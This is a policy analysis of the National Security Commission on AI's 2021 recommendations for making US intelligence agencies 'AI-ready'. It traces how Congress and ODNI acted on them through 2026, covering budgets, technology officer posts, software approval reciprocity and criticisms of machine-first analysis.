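# The National Security Commission on AI's recommendations for US intelligence agencies, and what became of them

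## The intelligence agencies and AI before the Commission's report

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the Commission) in 2018 as a temporary body to advise on AI and national security. Its fifteen members approved their *Final Report* on 1 March 2021. In the fifth of its sixteen chapters, they told Congress and the President that US intelligence agencies should be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning that staff would have basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI at every stage of intelligence work. To achieve this, they proposed new posts at the centre of the intelligence system, faster approval of software, AI analysis of public information and reform of security clearances. By then, the agencies had been buying computing power and writing AI plans for some years. The office that coordinated them had limited power over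 them, and several of the Commission's proposals were meant to strengthen it.

### Eighteen organizations and one coordinator

The US intelligence community (IC) consists of 18 organizations that collect and analyse intelligence. Two are independent agencies, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), according to ODNI's *Members of the IC*. ODNI coordinates the other organizations. Nine belong to the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates spy satellites, and the intelligence arms of the five armed services. The remaining seven belong to five other departments. The FBI, for example, is part of the Justice Department.

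The CIA supplies intelligence to senior policymakers, and its director also manages the government's use of human sources. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), one of the nine Defense Department members of the intelligence community, analyses mapping data and imagery from satellites and other sources. It supports military forces and civilian leaders, and also tracks floods and fires.

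Intelligence work follows a sequence of steps called the intelligence cycle. In the first step, tasking, a policymaker asks a question, and officials write it down as a requirement and rank it against others. During collection, agencies question human sources, intercept communications or point satellites. Processing turns what they gather into something usable, such as a translated transcript. Analysts then work out what the material means, and in the last step, dissemination, agencies deliver a report to the policymaker who asked.

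A task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thought this routine was out of date. Its report, *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* (2021), argued that agencies turn to their own satellites and spies by reflex, when the answer may already be in their files or freely available outside. The task force also worried that a fixed order of steps encourages linear thinking.

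Open-source intelligence (OSINT) uses information that anyone can read or buy. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) defined the term broadly, to include newspapers, broadcasts, social media, government reports and budgets, academic papers, companies' financial statements and commercial satellite imagery. The IC had set up an Open Source Center in 2005, which in 2015 became the Open Source Enterprise, a unit of the CIA. Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued in 2019 that open sources would always come second inside an agency devoted to secrets, and that open-source work should have its own agency.

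Congress created ODNI in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Previously, one official, the Director of Central Intelligence, ran the CIA, managed the wider intelligence community and advised the President. The commission that investigated the attacks recommended taking the management job away from the head of the CIA, and Congress did so in 2004, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024) recounts. The new Director of National Intelligence (DNI) became head of the community and the President's principal adviser on intelligence. But Congress left the agencies in their departments and told the President to implement the reform in a way that does "not abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads. That provision survives as a note in *Title 50—War and National Defense* of the US Code.

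The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes two intelligence budgets. The National Intelligence Program (NIP) pays for strategic intelligence, including all of the CIA and ODNI, and the Military Intelligence Program (MIP) pays for the tactical intelligence that forces in the field need. For fiscal year 2024, Congress appropriated $76.5 billion for the NIP and $29.8 billion for the MIP. The DNI draws up the NIP budget each year, but the money reaches the agencies through the heads of their departments. In 2013, more than 90 percent of NIP money was in the Defense Department's budget, "notionally under DNI control", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending and Appropriations*.

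*Title 50—War and National Defense* tightly limits the Director's power to move money after Congress has appropriated it. The White House budget office has to approve, and the money must go to a higher-priority intelligence activity. The total taken from any one department or agency in a year must also stay below $150 million and below 5 percent of its NIP funds, unless the head of that department agrees to more. $150 million is about 0.2 percent of the 2024 program. The Director's other powers include setting priorities for collection and analysis and, in most cases, blocking agencies from shifting NIP money on their own. These powers are better suited to steering the agencies' intelligence work than to making them buy the same software.

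In technology the agencies were especially independent. A National Academies committee interviewed their research managers for the National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022). It found that each agency had its own science and technology organization, with a history and a research culture older than ODNI, and that the managers had wide latitude over what to fund. ODNI has a Director of Science and Technology, but the committee judged the role to be "more coordinator than leader". Some of the people it interviewed did credit the holder of the post with better communication between agencies. (ODNI is a smaller office now: DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, reported the cut in July of that year.)

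### More video than anyone could watch

In 2017 General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his command had a daily requirement for more than 2,800 hours of full-motion video, the continuous footage that drones record. To illustrate the case for AI, the Commission calculated that if one analyst could watch 10 hours a day, the command would need 280 people just to watch the footage, without analysing it.

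The number is rough, and probably low for the task it describes. With eight-hour shifts it rises to 350, and neither figure allows for days off. But Votel was describing what his command required, which may not be what it received, and footage can be useful without someone watching every hour of it live. The Commission said most of the footage is irrelevant and wanted software to pick out the few frames that people should look at. It saw similar uses for software in transcribing and summarizing speech, finding connections in bulk intercepts, and flagging departures from normal behaviour as an early warning.

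Robert Cardillo, then director of the NGA, had made the same argument with a much bigger number. He estimated in 2017 that, at the accelerating pace of collection, processing all the imagery of 2037 would take over 8 million imagery analysts. The forecast is hard to take seriously because it extrapolates a trend for twenty years, but it made clear that hiring would not solve the problem, and ODNI put it on the first page of its AI strategy.

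### The cloud contract and the AIM strategy

Machine learning needs a lot of computing power and data, preferably where more than one agency can reach them. The IC took a first step toward this in 2013, when the CIA contracted with Amazon for a commercial cloud service for the whole community. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) cited the contract as a reason to regard the IC as an early mover within government.

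Six years later, on 16 January 2019, ODNI released the strategy under the name Augmenting Intelligence using Machines, or AIM, according to C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* (2019). The strategy, ODNI's *The AIM Initiative* (2019), covers what it calls "AAA" technologies: artificial intelligence, process automation, and the augmentation of intelligence officers. Automation means handing a well-defined, repetitive process entirely to a machine, while augmentation means giving a human expert better tools for analysis or planning. ODNI defined AI loosely, as programming machines to do tasks that copy or extend parts of human thinking, and noted that every application then in use was "narrow", or built for a single purpose.

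Some agencies already had AI projects. ODNI gave three reasons for wanting a common strategy anyway. Agencies were competing with each other, as well as with industry, for the same few specialists. Machine learning needs large sets of labelled data, which agencies would have to share. And all of it rested on digital infrastructure that no agency could treat as its own affair. The plan had four objectives, in rough order of time:

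- Immediately, and without end: build up shared infrastructure and data, and learn more about foreign work on AI.
- In the short term: adopt the best narrow AI that companies and open-source developers had to offer.
- In the medium term: invest where ODNI saw gaps, in AI assurance (knowing when a system will fail or can be fooled) and in multimodal AI, which relates different kinds of material such as intercepted audio and video.
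- In the long term: pay for basic research on "sense-making", the ability to understand such material in context.

Most radically, ODNI declared that trained models, like data, were assets of the whole community rather than of the agency that made them. An agency that had to keep its training data secret should at least share the model and the lessons it had learned. ODNI also planned an AIM Center, staffed from across the IC and by experts from industry, to build prototypes. It wanted the security certification of new software to get priority so that code could reach classified networks sooner. The Commission later addressed delays in certification too.

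For a document from early 2019, the strategy is realistic about the technology's limits. ODNI warned that an image classifier trained on ground-level photographs may fail on pictures taken from above, that tiny changes to an input can fool a good model, and that models become less accurate as the world changes ("concept drift"). It also complained that too many AI projects began without any measure of success.

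The strategy was much vaguer about how this would happen. Its objectives had time horizons but no dates, and an implementation plan was to supply the details. ODNI's second-ranking official, the Principal Deputy Director, oversaw the work together with a committee of deputies from across the community. This was reasonable for an office that has to persuade agencies, but weak if an agency preferred not to share its models. By October 2020, NSCAI credited ODNI with important steps and said the IC now had to carry out the strategy "in a coordinated way". Three months later, the Commission's draft found that some agencies had made great strides, but that problems with authorities, policies, budgets, data sharing and technical standards still held the community back.

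### How the Commission's proposals took shape

Congress established the Commission in section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. It asked for advice on many subjects, including research funding, the workforce, and the ethics and military risks of AI, so intelligence was only a small part of the work. Congress and the executive branch nominated the fifteen commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. The other members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business; and Jason Matheny, who had directed IARPA, the intelligence community's research funding agency.

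Defense One's *66 Ways to Beat China in AI* described the Commission as mostly private-sector technology experts. They brought knowledge that the agencies lacked, but some of their companies sold computing to the government, which they were advising to buy more of it. Jassy's company already held the intelligence cloud contract. The Commission did much of its business in public, which is some safeguard. By its own count in the NSCAI final report, it held five public plenary sessions, totaling about 15 hours, and posted more than 700 pages of draft material for comment.

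The commissioners started work in the spring of 2019 and made some recommendations before their final report. The first with a direct bearing on intelligence came in early 2020, when they proposed a Steering Committee on Emerging Technology chaired jointly by the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and ODNI's Principal Deputy Director. They wanted leaders who could push AI from the top and were senior enough to override their own bureaucracies.

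In October 2020 the commissioners voted on 66 recommendations at a public online meeting. Four were for the intelligence community: create a chief technology officer for the community, with a fund for promising AI projects; add a technology annex to the National Intelligence Strategy; set common technical standards that the new officer could enforce; and take a "coordinated and federated approach" to using AI on open sources. Work told reporters that the officer and a stronger counterpart at the Pentagon would drive a "top-down push", Federal News Network reported.

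The Commission plainly modeled the role it proposed for ODNI's Director of Science and Technology on the Pentagon. It pointed out that the law gives the Defense Department's technology chief authority over research and prototyping across the department, and gives ODNI's director no equivalent. But the Pentagon's official works for a Secretary who runs the whole department, while ODNI's would issue rules to agencies that mostly sit in departments run by other Cabinet members. The commissioners seem to have seen this difficulty, because they also wanted the director to be able to temporarily withhold AI research money from any agency that ignored the standards. They were more cautious about open-source intelligence. They quoted Zegart and Morell's case for a new agency at length but did not recommend one. Each agency would develop its own open-source work, and ODNI would supply common rules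 and shared contracts.

By January 2021 NSCAI had expanded these four items into a draft chapter that opened with the 2025 goal and included a second goal for 2030. It had added material on how agencies approve software, on links with the Defense Department and on collecting intelligence about foreign technology. It also warned that none of the recommendations would work without substantial reform of security clearances.

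The draft refers readers to the CSIS task force's report, published the same month, for examples of AI at each step of the intelligence cycle and arguments for more technical intelligence. The task force made more than 100 recommendations, including a technology fund for the DNI and a study of whether OSINT needed its own agency. The Commission concentrated on posts, authorities and standards, but CSIS concluded that the main obstacle was the agencies' culture, because they disliked risk, trusted their established methods and preferred secret sources to public ones. If CSIS was right, a new chief technology officer would help less than the Commission hoped.

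The Commission and the task force agreed on much else, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two groups were not independent. Matheny sat on both. The task force's members included Zegart, as well as Votel and Cardillo, who had supplied the figures about video and imagery analysts. The task force also relied on the Commission's work and thanked the Commission for it. The task force's first co-chair was Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA. She left at the end of July 2020 and in 2021 became Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the office that both groups wanted to take on more.

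## What the 2021 chapter recommended

Chapter 5 of NSCAI's *The Final Report*, "AI and the Future of National Intelligence", has a separate Blueprint for Action with more detailed steps for carrying it out. The January 2021 draft of the chapter already listed six actions for reaching the 2025 goal and gave reasons for each. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* condenses the final chapter into one paragraph, which includes stronger technology leaders at ODNI, the use of open sources, the collection of intelligence on foreign science, and new ways of dividing work between people and machines. It omits the risk council and clearance reform, both of which the draft covers.

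The Commission expected AI to benefit intelligence more than any other national security mission. Its draft listed tools for sifting video and intercepts, as well as biometric software that recognizes faces, voices and the way people walk. It expected the biggest gain to come from data fusion, which combines material from different kinds of sources into one picture. The Commission also had a defensive reason to hurry, because rivals were adopting the same tools, which could make US agencies easier to deceive and their sources easier to expose.

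### Software first, analysts second

The Commission's definition of "AI-ready" covers only skills and tools. The Commission set out changes to daily work in separate instructions, which were to take effect immediately.

The chapter recommended that agencies automate each stage of the intelligence cycle as far as possible. AI systems would process all available data before an analyst reviewed it. Agencies would produce every finished report in two versions, one for people and one that other agencies' software could import automatically. The Commission acknowledged that this would require an entirely different approach to writing and reviewing reports.

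Suppose a policymaker wants to know whether a foreign navy is preparing its submarines to leave port. Traditionally, a collection manager would request satellite passes over the base, an imagery analyst would examine the pictures, a linguist would translate any intercepts, and another analyst would write a report from the results. Under the Commission's plan, software would adjust the satellites' schedule in near-real time. Where bandwidth was limited, a sensor with its own processor could select the data worth sending. Other software would count the submarines at the pier, translate the intercepts and local newspapers, compare everything with the base's usual activity, and flag the most important items for an analyst, using conditions the analyst had set.

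The analyst would then interpret the material and write the report. The machine-readable version might list the location, date, number of vessels and level of confidence in separate fields, though the Commission prescribed no format in the draft. A military warning system could use those fields to update its estimate within seconds, and the new estimate could prompt another satellite pass. The analyst would therefore start from material selected by software, and the analyst's conclusion might pass through several other systems before another person saw it.

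### Six actions for 2025

Intelligence agencies assess the security of new systems under a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Commission found the framework useful overall, but thought it could delay approval of new software and keep the agencies behind commercially available AI tools. It wanted officials to consider the operational risk of going without a tool as well as the technical risk of adopting it. A Senior Risk Management Council in ODNI would weigh the two, with the aim of getting analysts the tools they needed.

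Authorization reciprocity, in which one agency accepts another's security approval without repeating the assessment, would become the standard. Agencies would automate routine software upgrades where they could, and collect data on what new tools achieved and the consequences of inaction, to persuade the intelligence committees in Congress to let them spend software money more flexibly. Reciprocity is probably the most practical idea in the chapter, because it removes duplicated work and needs no new technology. The council is harder to judge, because the Commission gave it a task in the draft but no explicit power to overrule a security officer who refuses approval, and that officer is likely to be blamed for a breach.

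The second action was to make ODNI's Director of Science and Technology the chief technology officer of the whole community (IC CTO). The IC CTO would oversee the AIM strategy, set and enforce common technical standards, and lead reform of how agencies buy technology. The officer would also set policy for and supervise research and engineering across the community, from early development through prototypes, experiments and testing. The Commission reasoned that an AI application can't spread from one agency to the next if their systems follow different standards. In October 2020, NSCAI had advised ODNI to adopt standards that industry already used, working closely with companies. The IC CTO and the Pentagon's technology chief would write the proposed technology annex together, setting out how each important technology would move from identification to use.

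The Commission asked for automated data exchange between the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department because military forces are among the main users of intelligence. One obstacle was that security managers and network administrators needed more confidence that fast exchanges could be secure. ODNI, the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (then the Pentagon's AI office) were to share tools, agree on testing methods and coordinate their projects to avoid paying twice for the same work. These duties overlap a good deal with the IC CTO's, and the draft doesn't specify who would decide if the Pentagon and ODNI preferred different standards.

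For open sources, the Commission kept the federated approach it had proposed in October 2020, and wanted agencies to bring open-source analysis into their existing processes wherever possible. It had argued that commercial networks now produced information that rivaled what governments collected, and that software could find patterns in it that people would miss. CSIS's *Move Over JARVIS, Meet OSCAR* described a possible cloud-based AI tool for open-source reporting, and cited estimates that such a tool could save an analyst up to 364 hours a year, or seven hours a week. That seems plausible for someone who spends most of the day reading, but it is an upper estimate for a tool that did not exist.

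The fifth action concerned scientific and technical intelligence, the study of other countries' research and engineering. The Commission wanted more of this work, with technically trained analysts guiding what the agencies collected. Commissioner Katharina McFarland said in AFCEA's *AI Offers to Change Every Aspect of Intelligence* that analysts had largely failed to foresee the convergence of biology and AI because the relevant information was held in separate compartments. To coordinate the work, the DNI would appoint an Emerging Technology Collection Executive in the National Intelligence Council, the part of ODNI that writes assessments for the whole community.

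An extra post might not have done much to reduce compartments. The National Academies' *A Vision for Strengthening the IC's Ability to Leverage S&T* (2022) found that ODNI already divided responsibility for science and technology among its Director of Science and Technology, its national intelligence officers and its national intelligence managers, and that this split created unhelpful compartments. The Commission's plan would have expanded the director's job and added another official.

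Finally, to help recruitment, the Commission called for clearance reform at the Top Secret level and above. Agencies would have to honour each other's clearances, and ODNI would develop an AI-enabled method for deciding who gets one, to shorten investigations significantly. In the final summary, the Commission called the shortage of digital talent the greatest impediment to being AI-ready by 2025. The draft's chapter on talent blamed the difficulty of doing meaningful work in government with modern tools more than low pay. If that is right, slow software approval also hurt recruitment, and faster clearances would bring people into offices where they still couldn't use the tools they knew.

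Using AI to grant clearances was one of the riskier ideas, because a mistake could end someone's career or admit a spy. The Commission cited a 2019 RAND study on the need for a scientific review of behavioural approaches to these decisions, which suggests that the evidence for any automated method was still limited.

### What was to follow by 2030

The 2025 goal was preparation for a larger one: the Commission wanted the agencies to rely, by 2030, on a continuous flow of analysis from all types of source, processed by linked AI systems that kept learning as new material arrived. Machines would lead a growing share of the work as analysts came to trust the systems. In its final report, the Commission told the agencies to aim to fully automate many tasks by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

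The first requirement was a common computing environment that could combine intelligence from separate agencies and sources. People often had to move raw data or finished reports between systems by hand, even though one type of intelligence frequently depends on another. For example, a human source's claim about a factory is more credible if intercepts or satellite images support it.

Fused data would then make predictive analysis the new standard. As evidence, the Commission cited the COVID-19 pandemic, when US Northern Command, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the National Guard Bureau built models from dozens of data sets to identify hotspots and match supplies to demand. The example is better evidence for combining data than for predicting what foreign governments will do. Coups and invasions are much rarer than infections, and the people planning them try to mislead observers.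 Pandemic forecasters could also check their predictions against hospital reports within days.

The Commission also asked for new forms of human-machine teaming. It wanted agencies to decide deliberately when a person should act alone, when a machine should, and when the two should work together. It left these decisions to the agencies, even though the decisions would determine how much authority the machines had.

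### A fund without a price, and a billion dollars for IT

One of the Commission's two requests for intelligence money, made in October 2020, was for a fund under ODNI's Director of Science and Technology. The fund would support AI projects with "outsized potential" that had no agency budget to move to when their research money ran out. The Commission wanted a similar fund at the Pentagon, where it had seen promising technology stall or be dropped before anyone could test it in realistic conditions. Its summary of the ODNI proposal did not include an amount.

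Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) sorted the final report's funding table by agency, with two lines for ODNI. "IC Funding for IT", a much broader item than the research-to-use fund, was to receive $1 billion in fiscal year 2022 and $9 billion in later years. A response to foreign malign influence was to receive $30 million. The research-to-use fund has no separate line, and the January draft of Chapter 5 does not mention it. The Commission may have dropped the fund or included it in the IT funding. It still asked ODNI in the executive summary to "empower and resource" its technology leaders, which is consistent with either possibility.

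A billion dollars would have been a modest part of the intelligence budget, about 1.3 percent of the National Intelligence Program for fiscal year 2024 and a slightly larger share of the smaller 2022 program. But it is more than six times what the DNI can normally move out of one department or agency in a year, so ODNI could not have paid for the plan by shifting existing funds.

The Commission's whole list came to more than $170 billion over several years. Federal Budget IQ called it "aspirational" because of the limits on federal spending. At a joint House hearing on 12 March 2021, no member asked directly about the overall funding. VentureBeat reported that two commissioners, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google, abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. It mentioned no abstentions on Chapter 5, although Microsoft, Google and Amazon all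 sell the kind of computing that new IT money would probably buy.

### Objections to machine-first analysis

When software searches for something rare, most of its alarms are false even if the software is good. Suppose that 100 images in a million show a missile launcher, and that a classifier flags 99 percent of those images and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will send analysts about 10,100 images, of which 99 show launchers, and it will miss one launcher. The classifier is still very useful, because it raises the share of relevant images from one in 10,000 to about one in 100, and without it nobody would look at most of the million. The risk is that people come to assume that somebody has checked the images it didn't flag.

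CSIS's *The Analytic Edge* identified barriers to AI-aided analysis in the data, the algorithms and the analysts themselves. Bias can enter through all three. A system trained on what analysts once marked as important will tend to pick out the same kinds of things, and an analyst who sees only its selections is unlikely to notice what it leaves out.

Explainability is a more specific problem for intelligence, because tradecraft standards require analysts to describe the strengths, limitations and possible biases of their sources. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, from May 2026, argues that these standards must expand to cover the data that went into an AI system, the prompts an analyst used and the reasons for choosing a model. The Commission's plan makes such records more necessary and harder to keep. If a system keeps learning, the version that supported a judgment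 in January may no longer exist in June. And if a machine-readable report omits a caveat, every system that takes in the report will treat a tentative judgment as a firm one.

Many of the intended users had doubts too. *AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, says some managers of analysts had banned generative AI or severely limited it, often to narrow jobs such as summarizing documents. They worried about technical limitations and unclear legal and policy guidance, and some doubted that the tools added much to the work of highly trained experts. The paper calls these concerns "well-founded at present", which is strong evidence because SCSP is the Commission's successor body and favours adoption. Models have become far more capable since 2024, which weakens the technical objection but does not resolve the unclear guidance.

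Even good software may not make the whole process fast. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* finds that results arrive in seconds, while agencies spend hours or days on coordination and validating sources. It also finds that AI works best with imagery, intercepts and open sources, because they are rich in data and easier to measure. Automating every stage "to the greatest extent possible" would therefore mean very different things at an imagery agency and at one that runs spies.

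The Commission had anticipated several of these objections. In the draft's introduction, NSCAI conceded that some AI systems were "narrow and brittle", and said that all of them needed rigorous testing, safeguards and an understanding of how they might behave differently outside the laboratory. The final report had a chapter on what the Commission called justified confidence, which proposed better testing, research on AI security and senior officials responsible for AI across the government. The Commission's main argument against waiting was that agencies with outdated tools would face better-equipped rivals.

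McFarland told AFCEA that people would always take part in analysis at some level, and that confidence would come from "starting small and building up". Agencies would train people and check that the software worked before using it more widely. This is sensible, but the Commission never explained how to reconcile it with the draft, which told agencies to start immediately on putting all available data through AI before anyone reviewed it.

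Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, credited the Commission with recognizing some dangers, but told VentureBeat that the government should establish civil rights protections before intelligence agencies and the military widely deployed AI systems. The Commission proposed stronger oversight and ways for people to seek redress, but did not recommend delaying deployment until these were in place.

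### No measure and little authority

The draft's definition of "AI-ready" has no number for how many staff need digital skills, no baseline for comparison and no one assigned to judge whether an agency meets it. In its executive summary, the Commission told defense leaders to set performance goals for AI and digital readiness, but it asked for nothing similar from the intelligence agencies. ODNI could have tracked the days needed to approve software, the number of approvals that one agency accepted from another, or the share of reports with a machine-readable version. SCSP later wrote that transforming the community requires a vision that aligns "strategies, actions, incentives, and metrics".

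The 2025 date also had a weak basis. When AFCEA suggested that it might be too ambitious, McFarland answered that China had been investing billions under a long-term plan. His answer gave a reason for urgency but no estimate of how long the work would take. Money for fiscal year 2022 could not arrive before October 2021, which left a little over three years until the start of 2025.

The plan also relied on ODNI to enforce standards on agencies that it did not run. In 2005, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction had called the new DNI's management duties "exceedingly difficult" in *Building an Integrated Intelligence Community*, and warned that briefing the President could crowd them out. A chief technology officer would have had time to concentrate on the job, but no more power over the agencies than the DNI could delegate.

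The Heritage Foundation's *Reforming Intelligence* describes the authorities of the Director of National Intelligence as relatively weak, and notes that some observers consider this "a feature, not a bug" because they fear too much centralization. AI somewhat strengthens their case. If every agency uses the same model, it may make the same mistake in all of them, and analysts at one agency would be less likely to catch another's error. Common data formats and shared security approvals carry less of this risk, since agencies can exchange reports easily while using different models to produce them.

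The January draft of Chapter 5 still has the chief technology officer enforcing standards, but no longer mentions the power to withhold research money that the Commission proposed in October.

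## What Congress and ODNI did about posts, rules and money, 2021 to 2026

Congress and ODNI took up many of the problems described in Chapter 5, but rarely in the way the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted a strong technology officer at ODNI, but Congress mostly gave new duties to officials in the separate agencies, and by late 2025 it was also making ODNI smaller. Congress made many of these changes through the Intelligence Authorization Act (IAA), the yearly law that sets rules and spending authority for the intelligence agencies. It often passes the IAA as part of the annual defense act.

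### An AI official in every agency

The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023 became law in December 2022 and devoted a title to emerging technology. According to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Fact Sheet on Fiscal Year 2023 Intelligence Authorization Act*, Congress mainly wanted to let smaller companies compete with large contractors for the agencies' business.

Section 6702 of the act made the DNI responsible for policies and standards on how agencies buy, develop and use AI, and on the data and computing AI needs. The DNI also had to give agency heads guidance on including AI in their parts of the National Intelligence Program budget. Each agency head had to choose a senior official to oversee AI and meet regularly with the DNI. The text is in ETO AGORA's online collection of AI laws and policies, under the title *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6702*.

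This is much of what the Commission wanted from its community-wide technology officer, the IC CTO, but it covers only AI and belongs to the DNI rather than to ODNI's Director of Science and Technology. It is also weaker, because the DNI has to consult the agencies on the standards and the section has no penalty, such as the Commission's early idea of withholding research money, for an agency that ignores them.

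Congress relied on reporting instead. *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6721* (ETO AGORA, 2022) gave each agency's AI lead 180 days to tell Congress what the agency was doing with AI and what extra money or authority it needed. Inspectors general had two years to audit each agency's progress and look for obstacles. One inspector general also had to audit the DNI's work as a coordinator, including whether agencies were sharing contracts and information. The DNI must send Congress four yearly reports on AI adoption, the last due in December 2026. Each must describe the systems every agency adopted, the AI posts it created or filled, and how well it complied with community policy.

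Another provision, in ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6723*, required a report by 1 January 2024 on how many people in each agency had AI as a main duty. This workforce report and the yearly reports could supply some of the baseline missing from the Commission's definition of "AI-ready", although the workforce report counts only specialists. The DNI may classify both, so the public may never see the best evidence on whether the agencies met the 2025 goal.

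### Six technology chiefs instead of one

A year later, in the act for fiscal year 2024, Congress adopted the title of chief technology officer but applied it to individual agencies. The U.S. Code's *Designation of a Chief Technology Officer* requires each head of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the FBI, the NGA, the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office to name a senior official to the post. The officer helps the agency head find and adopt technology the agency needs for its mission.

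The IC CTO that the Commission wanted could, for example, have chosen one format for reports and made every agency use it. Six separate technology officers might each choose a good format, but if the formats differ, their agencies' systems can't exchange reports without translation. The law doesn't require the six officers to coordinate with each other, and it doesn't cover the other twelve members of the IC.

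The law also bars the six officers from serving at the same time as the chief information officer, chief data officer or principal science officer of any intelligence agency. Congress apparently wanted someone whose only job was to bring in new technology. The Commission had proposed nearly the opposite, adding the CTO's job to that of ODNI's existing science director. The law does not give that director the community-wide title, and Congress later assigned several of the proposed duties to other officials.

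Under the narrower version, each CTO knows their own agency's systems and works for the person who controls its budget, so they can probably get a tool into use faster than an ODNI official could. But the Commission complained mainly about differences between agencies, and six separate officers do little to remove them.

### The 2024 roadmap and memorandum

In May 2024 ODNI published *Vision for the IC Information Environment*, a five-year plan for the intelligence community's technology. Avril Haines, then the DNI, and Adele Merritt, the community's chief information officer, signed it, and more than 100 technical leaders from across the agencies contributed. They agreed on five areas for investment: computing and networks, cybersecurity, collaboration, data, and advanced technology with a workforce able to use it.

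The section on cloud computing shows that much basic work remained. The IC was moving from the single provider it had hired in 2013 to several competing ones. This gave agencies more choice, but software running on one company's system now had to be able to use data held by another. ODNI aimed to issue guidance on this in fiscal year 2026 and to carry out a plan for the whole multi-cloud system in 2027. It also set a 2026 target for expanding high-performance computing and planned to keep improving the network until 2029. On ODNI's schedule, some of the infrastructure for AI would not be ready until well after the Commission's 2025 date.

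The dates were also only recommendations, so an agency that missed a target would not break any rule. ODNI wrote that the roadmap "is not an implementation plan and does not mandate IC element action". It was meant to inform senior officials' spending decisions, and the chief information officers planned to update it every year. Because the agencies helped to write the roadmap, it may have a better chance of being followed than a plan imposed on them.

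In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to manage the risks of their most sensitive uses. In July 2025, after Biden had left office, the committee report in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) still treated the memorandum as a current standard. The committee wanted to write requirements for "high-impact" AI systems into law, consistent with the memorandum and with the Trump administration's guidelines for civilian agencies.

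Congress left that section out of the final act. A president can change or revoke a memorandum without asking Congress, while a statute would have lasted until Congress repealed it.

### New duties for the AI officers

U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law in December 2025, went further than the 2022 law in telling agencies how to manage AI. It turned the agencies' AI leads into chief AI officers and gave tasks to a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community. That officer, or another whom the DNI chooses, must set standards for testing AI models in proportion to their risk, with benchmarks for common uses such as machine translation and recognizing objects in images. The community's chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test a model before they buy it.

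The community's chief information officer has until 18 December 2026 to identify AI systems that other agencies could reuse without much modification. For those systems, each agency's chief AI officer must adopt a policy that promotes sharing of code, models and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). ODNI declared trained models to be community assets in its 2019 AIM strategy. Congress has now given that idea some legal force, but agencies have to share only as far as is practical and consistent with protecting their sources and methods. A reluctant agency could probably use one of those exceptions to avoid sharing.

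Every agency head must also track how well the agency's AI performs. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* says agencies should record any readily available information about where a system's training data came from, test the system in real-world conditions, and decide in advance when they would retrain it or stop using it. This partly answers the objection that nobody could later reconstruct how an AI system supported a judgment, but it covers only the system, not the prompts an analyst used or the resulting report.

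The community's chief AI officer and chief information officer together now do much of what the Commission wanted from the IC CTO. A drawback is that one is responsible for testing standards and the other for reusable systems and model contract terms. The DNI could still give the testing standards to the Director of Science and Technology, but the act doesn't require it.

The Commission had proposed another official, the Emerging Technology Collection Executive, to coordinate intelligence on foreign science. Congress divided up this work too. The 2022 act required a working group on China's economic and technological capabilities. The 2025 act required a strategy for sharing intelligence on critical technologies, and required six agencies, including ODNI and the CIA, to each name a senior official for biotechnology. These officials should bring more expertise to the subject, but they could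 easily reproduce the compartments that Commissioner McFarland had blamed for earlier failures.

Some newer provisions deal with threats that Chapter 5 barely covered. Congress told the DNI to write standards for removing the Chinese AI application DeepSeek from the agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security. It also told the National Security Agency to publish guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign governments.

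### Shared security approvals

Authorization reciprocity is the clearest case of ODNI doing roughly what the Commission asked. In *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort*, published on 26 March 2026, ODNI announced that it had launched a shared repository of security authorizations for the whole IC. It had also issued policies and standards to promote reciprocity between the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

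The repository should let agencies reuse each other's software assessments. If the NGA has tested a translation program, another agency that wants to use it can look up the results and check only what is different about its own network. Previously, that agency might have repeated the whole assessment.

ODNI said that the repository was "ending duplicative hardware and software assessment", but it did not say how many approvals agencies had shared or estimate how many days this had saved. The repository makes earlier test results available but does not oblige a cautious security officer to rely on them. ODNI's policies "promote" reciprocity, which may be weaker than making it standard practice, as the Commission wanted. The obvious measure of reciprocity would be how often agencies accept an approval from the repository without repeating the tests.

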